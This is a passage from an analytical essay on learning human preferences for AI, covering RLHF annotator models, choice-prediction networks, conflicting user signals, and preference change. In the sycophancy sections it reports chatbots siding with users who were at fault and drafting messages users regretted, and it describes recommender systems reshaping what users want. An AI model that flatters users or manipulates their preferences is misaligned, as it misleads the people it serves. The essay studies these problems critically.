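Knox and colleagues prove that if people followed the regret model and gave an unlimited number of judgements, a learner using that model would find the best behaviour. A learner that adds up rewards has no such guarantee, even if people judge clips by their total reward. In tests with human preferences, the regret model also led to better-performing reward functions. These tests used small tasks, and Knox and colleagues leave combining the model with deep learning to future work. The choice between the two models also matters for chatbot replies, because an annotator may judge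 an opening question such as "What symptoms do you have?" by where she expects the conversation to go.

### What annotators believe about the system

The regret model assumes that annotators measure each clip against perfect behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that annotators measure it against what they think the system can do. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a less capable car may fall off.

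Suppose the inland road is worth 0, a safe trip by the cliff is worth 10, and a fall is worth −90. If the chance of a fall is q, the cliff road is worth 10 − 100q on average, so it is better only if q is below 10%. An annotator who thinks the car falls 1% of the time values the cliff road at 9 and will almost certainly prefer it. If the trained car falls 30% of the time, following her preference yields −20 on average. She wants the same thing as the developer but underestimates how often the car falls.

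Dandekar and colleagues argue that an annotator should judge behaviour by what the system will be able to do after training, which may fall short of the best conceivable behaviour. They tested this with simulated annotators and a simulated agent crossing a grid next to a cliff. The agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and each annotator assumed a particular fraction. When the agent made no random moves, it earned an average return of 7.9 with an annotator who assumed this correctly and 3.5 with one who assumed that half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it averaged −7.4 with a correct annotator and −8.5 with one who assumed no random moves. The correct assumption gave the best result at three of the four noise levels, but when 10% of moves were random, assuming that none were gave a better result.

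They also ran an experiment with people. Before comparing pairs of driving videos, some participants watched the car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. The clips in the comparisons all showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Each group had 46 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups. Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

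The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, which might have affected the result. A crash video could also make people think about danger in general, without changing what they believe about this car. Participants' written comments on the car's skills were more negative after the crash video, which supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out the effect of thinking about danger. A follow-up study could show some participants a crash by a different car. If that had the same effect, beliefs about this car would not be the main cause.

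Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators representative examples of what the system currently does before they make comparisons. This recommendation could also apply to chatbots. An annotator may prefer a reply that works out a medicine dose to one that refers the user to a pharmacist, because the dose is correct. If she knew that the chatbot gets one dose in ten wrong, she might prefer the referral. If a developer showed her only the chatbot's best answers, she would choose the calculation more often, and the developer would learn less about what she wants the chatbot to do.

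### Choice models trained on large datasets

These models all start from a researcher's idea of how people choose, but with enough data, a machine might find a better one. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices online for more than 13,000 pairs of gambles, by far the largest dataset of its kind at the time, and trained neural networks on nearly 10,000 of the pairs. They first constrained the networks to follow an existing theory, then relaxed its assumptions one at a time. A network that had to give each outcome a value and each probability a weight learned curves much like those of prospect theory. A network that could process both gambles together predicted choices more accurately, which suggests that the value of a gamble depends partly on its alternative.

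Peterson and colleagues also looked for a model that people could understand. The best was a mixture of two value curves and two probability curves, in which a network sets the weight on each curve for a given pair of gambles. It predicted choices almost as well as the unrestricted network.

In 2024, Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that models trained on this dataset transferred poorly to choices made in a laboratory. Even when one gamble was clearly better than the other, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split than the laboratory participants' choices. When Thomas and colleagues added a model of random error to a network trained on laboratory data, it predicted the online choices better than any other model that hadn't trained on them. Part of what looked like a new theory of choice may therefore just describe online participants' inattention. Developers could make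 a similar mistake, since many annotators work in similar conditions.

Marcel Binz and colleagues extended the approach to many other tasks in 2025. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and trained a language model called Centaur to predict each choice. On participants who were not in its training data, Centaur predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also did well on some experiments with altered stories or unfamiliar tasks.

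Critics doubt that Centaur arrives at these predictions the way people arrive at their choices. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, when people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always choose the option labelled J. A model that understood the instructions should have predicted J every time, but Centaur often continued to predict the choices that people had made under the original instructions, perhaps by following patterns in their earlier answers. Centaur is still accurate on ordinary experiments, but these results make it risky to rely on when conditions change, as they do when a system trained to maximise a reward produces replies that nobody has judged before.

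### Whether predicting choices identifies wants

Even if Centaur predicted human behavior perfectly, it would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which already assumes that the learner can predict everything a person does. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes she could quit. A model could correctly predict every cigarette she smokes and still be wrong about what she values.

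The fit of Peterson and colleagues' mixture model does not support dividing its parts into wants and mistakes. The parts have names like "value" and "probability weight", so a developer might take the value curves as what people want and the weights as their mistakes. But if people overweight small probabilities because they enjoy long shots, the weights are part of what they want. Oprea's experiment with mirrors bears on this question because it removed the risk from the options, and no amount of data on ordinary gambles could have replaced it.

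Shah and colleagues showed in simulations that how well a method predicts a person's choices can differ greatly from how well it identifies what she wants. They measured how accurately each method predicted a person's moves on new grids and how much reward a machine could earn for her by acting on the inferred rewards. The figures below are for a simulated person who always chose optimally.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
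|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no optimal starting point | 72% | 3% |
| Learned planner, optimal starting point | 64% | 89% |
| Exact planner | 26% | 98% |

The method that predicted her moves best was almost useless for helping her, and the one that predicted them worst helped her most. The exact planner's low prediction score is partly an artefact, because a square often has several equally good moves and a learner with the right goal may still pick a different move from hers. These ties don't explain the first row, where the network could combine wrong rewards with a wrong planner and still predict her moves because the two errors cancelled out.

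Developers therefore need some cases in which they know what people want independently of how they choose. They could pay participants to pursue an assigned goal, such as finding the reply with the fewest factual errors, and test whether a learning method can infer that goal from their clicks despite their mistakes. A method that inferred a liking for long replies would fail, even if it predicted the next click well. Passing the test would be a limited reason to trust the method on goals that nobody assigned, because people probably have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues point out. An annotator who checks facts carefully when she is paid to find errors may not do so when she is simply asked which reply she prefers.

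## Which judgements should count when they conflict

If an annotator chooses one reply when she is paid to find errors and another when asked which she prefers, both choices may be free of mistakes. People can want incompatible things at once, or want one thing at night and another in the morning. A learner that could separate a person's wants from her errors would still have to decide which want to act on.

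### One person, three signals

Nadia, a hypothetical phone user, scrolled through videos in bed until after midnight on 24 of the last 30 nights. On the other six, she read a novel. She uses her phone to rate her enjoyment during each activity, giving scrolling an average of 3 out of 10 and the novel 6. On Sunday afternoons, when she has time to think, she says she wants to stop scrolling at eleven and go to sleep.

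| Signal | What a learner infers | What the app does at eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: she scrolls on 80% of nights | Scrolling scores 1.39 higher than reading | Plays the next video |
| Felt liking: 3 for scrolling, 6 for reading | She would be happier with the novel, or with better videos | Suggests the novel, or looks for videos she would rate above 6 |
| Considered judgement: she wants to stop | Sleep matters more to her than either | Closes |

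The last two signals can also conflict. If the app finds videos that she rates 8, a learner that maximises liking will keep her up later than before.

Psychology can explain where each signal comes from. The scrolling could come from habit, or from wanting without liking. The ratings reflect how she feels, and her Sunday statement may be a conclusion she reached by arguing with herself. But these explanations don't settle which signal should count. Someone who dismisses the scrolling because it is a habit is assuming that habits shouldn't count.

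One reason to trust Nadia's Sunday judgement is that it takes more into account, including how she feels at work the next day. But it may leave out how she feels in the evening. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that states such as hunger and arousal change which outcomes people find desirable. On Sunday Nadia isn't tired or lonely, so she may misjudge her evenings as much as she misjudges her mornings at midnight.

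The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people also have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that craving not to move her to act, and Frankfurt thought she could make the second desire more truly her own by identifying with it. Nadia's wish to stop scrolling is similar. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a desire about other desires is still only a desire, so its authority must come from something else. If Nadia wants to stop only because an advertisement for a sleep clinic made her feel ashamed, her wish to stop is hardly more her own than her desire to scroll, even though it is a wish about that desire.

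### Giving people what they choose

The simplest policy is to satisfy the preferences people reveal by their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many papers on recommender systems take this approach, presuming that the items people are most likely to engage with are the ones they find most rewarding. A good argument for the policy is that people have to give something up to make a choice, but not to state a good intention. A man who says he wants to read Tolstoy but watches football every evening may simply prefer football. The policy also stops a company from overruling people in the name of their own good.

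The strongest objection to satisfying people's choices is that people make some choices to restrain others. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported in 2022 that people used their phones substantially less when they could set limits on their future screen time. They estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on their economic model, but they observed people setting the limits directly. If Nadia sets an eleven o'clock limit at lunchtime and taps "ignore" at midnight, she has made two conflicting choices, and a rule of satisfying her choices doesn't determine which one the app should follow.

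This policy is justified only if people's choices reflect their interests at least as well as any other available signal. Regular regret would be evidence against it, especially if people kept reversing the same choices when they had time to reconsider. Ratings let a user give a thumbs-down to something she couldn't stop watching, but they aren't necessarily a better signal, because people also approve of things that may be bad for them.

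### Approval and its consequences

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied chatbots that flatter people or take their side too readily. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by writers the forum had judged to be at fault. Eleven AI models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* gives the example of someone who left rubbish on the branches of a tree in a park that had no bins. The forum blamed the visitor, while an AI reply called leaving it there reasonable.

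Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half talked to a version that endorsed their actions, and half to one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, those whose actions were endorsed felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the replies about 9% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot. The effects on both judgements were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict.

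One of those experiments also showed that a reply's rating can change without its influence changing. Some participants believed that a person had written the reply, and others believed that an AI had. Those who believed it was human rated its quality 0.64 points higher, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer who used the ratings to measure the reply's influence would have been misled.

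The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as agreement, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues also measured everything straight after the exchange. Nobody established who was at fault in the 800 personal conflicts, and an apology isn't always in a person's interest. The study shows that people prefer replies that leave them less willing to make peace. To show that people approved replies they would later judge to be wrong, researchers would have to ask them again after a few weeks, when they knew how the conflict had turned out.

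In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for later regret in real conversations. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, that the user would hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or that the user would let it make decisions or write messages that ought to express the user's own values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, severe risk to beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

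Some conversations showed that harm had followed. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude.

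To find out what users thought of such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up in these exchanges with the share across the whole sample.

| What was at risk | Conversations with a moderate or severe risk | Conversations with signs that the harm had happened |
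|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The two columns describe different conversations, and the researchers didn't follow anyone from the first to the second, so the ratings suggest, but don't show, that users approve of harmful advice until they act on it. The signs of harm to actions and value judgements often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings in those cells partly result from how harm was defined. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and a rating covers the whole conversation instead of one reply.

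The row on beliefs is more troubling for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by asking people later, because later judgements are better than earlier ones only when people have learned something in between. A user who still holds a false belief has no reason to rate the conversation that gave it to her poorly. Most users in this group said they still held the belief, and did not express regret.

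Users' approval doesn't have to carry over directly into a trained system. Sharma and colleagues also wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit these behaviours from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and selected among them using one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies as a reward model does. Selecting for higher scores neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of harmful replies. The preference model was trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset any tendency to score harmful replies highly.

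### What people would want if they knew more

If people can approve of something because of false beliefs, a developer could try to satisfy the preferences they would have without those beliefs. Philosophers call these informed or idealised preferences. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of her, who made no errors of reasoning, would want her actual self to want. The ideal Nadia might need no distraction at night, but the actual Nadia does, so the ideal Nadia might advise her to have half an hour of videos followed by the novel.

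Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in 2004. He suggested that a powerful machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, but only where what they would want agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

This answer is hard to reject in its modest form. An annotator who prefers a reply only because she thinks its medicine dose is correct would want a developer to act on the correct dose. The answer becomes harder to defend as the idealisation increases. In the 1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that there may be no single fully informed version of a person. To compare a nun's life with a nightclub owner's, Nadia would have to know what each is like from the inside, but living one could change how she experienced the other, so her verdict might depend on which she experienced first.

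Evidence on constructed preferences supports this worry. People priced a mug differently when they thought of reasons in a different order, and professionals made different decisions about their own field depending on an AI agent's leanings, which were set by a coin flip. If such effects shrink as people learn more, idealisation can aim at a single set of preferences. Otherwise, the question of what Nadia would want if she knew everything has several conflicting answers.

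Researchers could test on a small scale whether informed judgements converge by giving groups the same full set of facts and arguments in different orders, with plenty of time to consider them. Convergence would support acting on informed preferences for that kind of question. If judgements still differed, a developer who claimed to know what users would ideally want would be choosing for them. This is the greatest practical danger of relying on informed preferences, because a user can't easily contradict a machine's prediction about a wiser version of herself.

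### Combining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't separate wants from errors, published a research agenda in 2019 that starts from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a ranking inside one of the simple mental models people use to think about a situation. At midnight Nadia compares watching another video with lying awake worrying, and ranks the video higher. On Sunday she compares a tired Monday with a rested one, and ranks the rested one higher. Neither mental model covers her whole life, so the two rankings can coexist.

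Armstrong proposes to collect these rankings, give each a weight, and combine them into a utility function by explicit rules. The rules also take account of meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as Nadia's wish that her calm judgements should count for more. If she has no view on how to settle a conflict, default rules settle it.

Suppose her late-night ranking has a weight of 5 in favour of scrolling and her Sunday ranking has a weight of 4 against. Adding them gives 5 − 4 = 1, so she should scroll. If her meta-preference halves the weight of anything she wants after eleven, the total is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, and she should stop. The result changes only if the meta-preference cuts the late-night weight by more than 20%.

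The method is attractive because, unlike a reward model, it makes the treatment of conflict visible, so Nadia could inspect the rule and disagree with it. The main objection is that the answer depends on the rule, and her psychology doesn't determine whether a meta-preference should cut a weight by half or by a tenth. Armstrong accepts that different reasonable versions of the process would produce different utility functions, and he aims for a good enough result rather than the one correct result. Someone must still decide what is good enough, which requires another judgement about what people want.

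The method also needs partial preferences to exist before anyone asks about them. Armstrong suggests finding some of them with hypothetical questions brief enough that people react without having time to develop new values. The research on framing suggests that even a brief question can create the ranking it was meant to reveal. Someone who has never compared tea with coffee may imagine a large coffee and a small tea, and choose the coffee because the cup is bigger. If rewording the hypotheticals often reversed people's answers, Armstrong's method would be combining the effects of its own questions. If most rankings stayed the same, the remaining dispute would be about how much weight to give each preference.

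### Treating kinds of value differently

Adding up weights assumes that every preference can be traded off against every other. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that AI researchers should instead distinguish kinds of value, because a food preference, a religious taboo and a career ambition work differently in the mind. People readily give up a favourite hotel for a lower price, but many would not break a religious commandment for any amount of money. Kinds of value also differ in how much people exaggerate them in public, how they spread through a culture, and how they change with age.

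The reasons behind a preference matter when a learner has to predict how people will respond to something new. Suppose three people refuse beef. One is allergic to it, one objects to killing animals, and one is worried about her heart. Their shopping records may look identical. When a shop starts selling beef grown from cells without slaughter, the first still can't eat it, the second may buy it, and the third will want to know how much saturated fat it contains. A learner that stored only a low score for beef would have no basis for predicting three different responses.

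Miller grants that a powerful enough learner might in principle discover such patterns from data without anyone labelling them, but asks how we would know that it had. With a list of kinds, developers would at least know what to test, since a system that predicts people's taste in films could still be wrong about their religion.

The more serious objection is that sorting values into kinds doesn't settle conflicts between them. We might class Nadia's scrolling as a craving and her wish to sleep as a commitment, but this favours sleep only if we already rank commitments above cravings. Always putting one kind of value first would also give absurd results. A person who values both her religious duties and the taste of coffee doesn't want a machine to ignore coffee whenever it could make prayer slightly more likely.

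A developer could test whether Miller's categories are useful by training one model on people's judgements alone and another on the same judgements labelled by category, then comparing how well they predict judgements in unfamiliar cases. The categories would matter less than Miller thinks if the labels didn't improve the predictions, or if people compromised on their supposedly absolute values as readily as on their preferences about hotel rooms.

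### Standards for a role

All these answers base the system's target on the person's own psychology. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system for general use shouldn't take anyone's preferences as its target, because preferences change and differ between contexts. They propose that a system should instead meet the standards that suit its social role. A general-purpose chatbot should act as a good assistant would, and a narrower system should follow criteria specific to its task. In their view, the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

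We already treat human roles this way. A good pharmacist follows professional standards that leave most decisions to the customer but rule out some sales, and she doesn't try to work out the customer's ideal self. A standard for video apps might require them to respect a limit the user set earlier in the day, make overriding it possible but slow, and send no notifications once the limit is reached. An app could meet this standard without deciding whether the real Nadia is the one who scrolls or the one who wants to stop.

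Preferences still provide evidence about what the standards should be, but people are asked a different question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current practice for confusing judgements about a particular norm with preferences that take everything into account. An annotator can think that a reply breaks a rule against flattery and still like it better. Developers can learn her judgement about the norm by asking whether a good adviser would give that reply, whereas asking only which reply she prefers tells them what she likes. Those who train chatbots on written principles already use something like the standard of a good adviser, though the company usually writes the principles itself.

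The strongest objection is that the conflict continues within the negotiation. Nadia, the video company, its advertisers and her employer all have something at stake, and the company knows far more than she does about how its app works, so an agreement may reflect their unequal bargaining power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods, which look for principles that people with different interests could each accept, but someone has to decide who takes part and what happens when they don't agree. "Good assistant" may also be too vague to settle hard cases, because people disagree about whether a good assistant does what it is told or speaks up.

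This answer depends on people agreeing more about how a role should be performed than about what they want, and holding those views steadily enough to negotiate. It doesn't require them to have stable utility functions. Both claims are testable. If people's judgements about a good adviser varied with wording as much as their choices between replies do, or if users, companies and regulators agreed no more about standards than about outcomes, role standards would have the same weakness as the preferences they replace.

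### When the system changes what people want

A recommendation system that learns from Nadia also affects what she will want next year. Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment should therefore govern how AI systems influence the way preferences develop, as well as how well they satisfy present ones. They describe four layers of preferences: immediate wants, goals that serve other ends, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Nadia may feel an urge to scroll, aim to relax after work, see herself as a reliable colleague and believe in looking after her health. Each layer can change, and interaction with technology is one cause.

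Suppose a viewer today values an evening of videos at 4 and a good night's sleep at 6. After a year of increasingly well-chosen videos, she would value an evening of them at 8 and sleep at 3. Without the videos, her values would stay as they are.

| Plan for the year | Outcome by today's values | Outcome by her values at the end |
|---|---|---|
| More videos | 4 | 8 |
| More sleep | 6 | 6 |

The app should let the user sleep if it follows her present values, but if it aims for her highest satisfaction at the end of the year, it should supply the videos, because changing her preferences is the easiest way to satisfy them. Always following her present values isn't safe either. A teenager who finds classical music boring might be glad at thirty that a teacher changed her mind, and a system that protected her present tastes would never try to change them. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues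 compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious.

Kanwal and Tran want a person's values to develop coherently, from accurate beliefs, undistorted by manipulation, and in ways she endorses on reflection. They also want the system to leave her with more power to act when the future is uncertain. These conditions exclude the most obvious abuses, but endorsement is a weak safeguard because a system that changes what Nadia wants may also change what she endorses. After a year of watching videos, she may say sincerely that sleep is overrated. Protection must therefore come mostly from the other conditions, which require someone to decide where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A company or government able to govern how millions of people's values develop would also have a power that many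 of them would refuse to grant.

The urgency of the problem depends on how easily systems change people and how long the changes last. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that making a choice can change a preference, mostly when the person's initial preference was weak or uncertain. This suggests that a chatbot will have more influence on unfamiliar questions than on whether someone loves her children. For social media, Allcott and colleagues found that people who were temporarily paid to use it less still used it less after the payments stopped, as we would expect if using it forms a habit. But a lasting change in use isn't necessarily a change in values. Researchers could randomly assign people to different recommendation systems for several months, return everyone to the same one, and then record their clicks and ask about their goals. If the groups soon became alike again, satisfying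 present preferences would be less dangerous than Kanwal and Tran suppose.

### Whether there are human values to learn

Some critics think all these answers wrongly assume that something in the mind corresponds to "human values", when the term is only a useful way of describing behaviour. They would compare values to the hunter in Orion, a pattern that people draw between real stars and that other cultures have drawn differently. We could describe Nadia as a tired person who values sleep, a lonely person who values company, or a set of habits that values nothing. On this view, if each description fits her behaviour, there is no further fact about what she values for a machine to discover.

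These sceptics point to evidence that situations can matter more than professed values. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students across a campus to give a short talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Whether a student helped was therefore mostly evidence of how late he was, rather than of his values. Reviews of personality research have also found that a person's behaviour in one situation typically correlates at no more than about 0.3 with her behaviour in another.

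A low correlation between single acts is compatible with a stable disposition, as the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979. If single acts have a correlation of r, the averages of two sets of n acts should have a correlation of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r at 0.3 and 20 acts in each set, the result is 6 / 6.7, or about 0.90. A learner that watches someone for months can therefore find a stable pattern that it couldn't find in a single evening. But this answers only part of the sceptic's case, because Nadia's average is also stable, at 80% scrolling, and it still conflicts with what she says every Sunday.

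The sceptic's case is stronger for close conflicts than for values in general. There may be no fact about whether Nadia really prefers the 40th video to sleep. But her behaviour, her enjoyment and her considered judgement would all count against an app that kept her awake by inventing messages from her daughter. Almost everyone wants to avoid being injured or losing the people they love, and a machine can learn that without a complete theory of value.

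Sceptics usually recommend relying less on learned values and more on laws, direct instructions or limits on what a machine can do. These measures don't need a single ranking of everything Nadia cares about, but whoever writes the laws or limits still has to judge what counts as harm. Scepticism would be more convincing if people's answers kept changing, even on serious matters, after they had time, accurate information and experience of the results, and less convincing if their choices, feelings and considered judgements then came closer together. A first test would be to let Nadia try a month with the limit and a month without it, then ask which she wants to keep.
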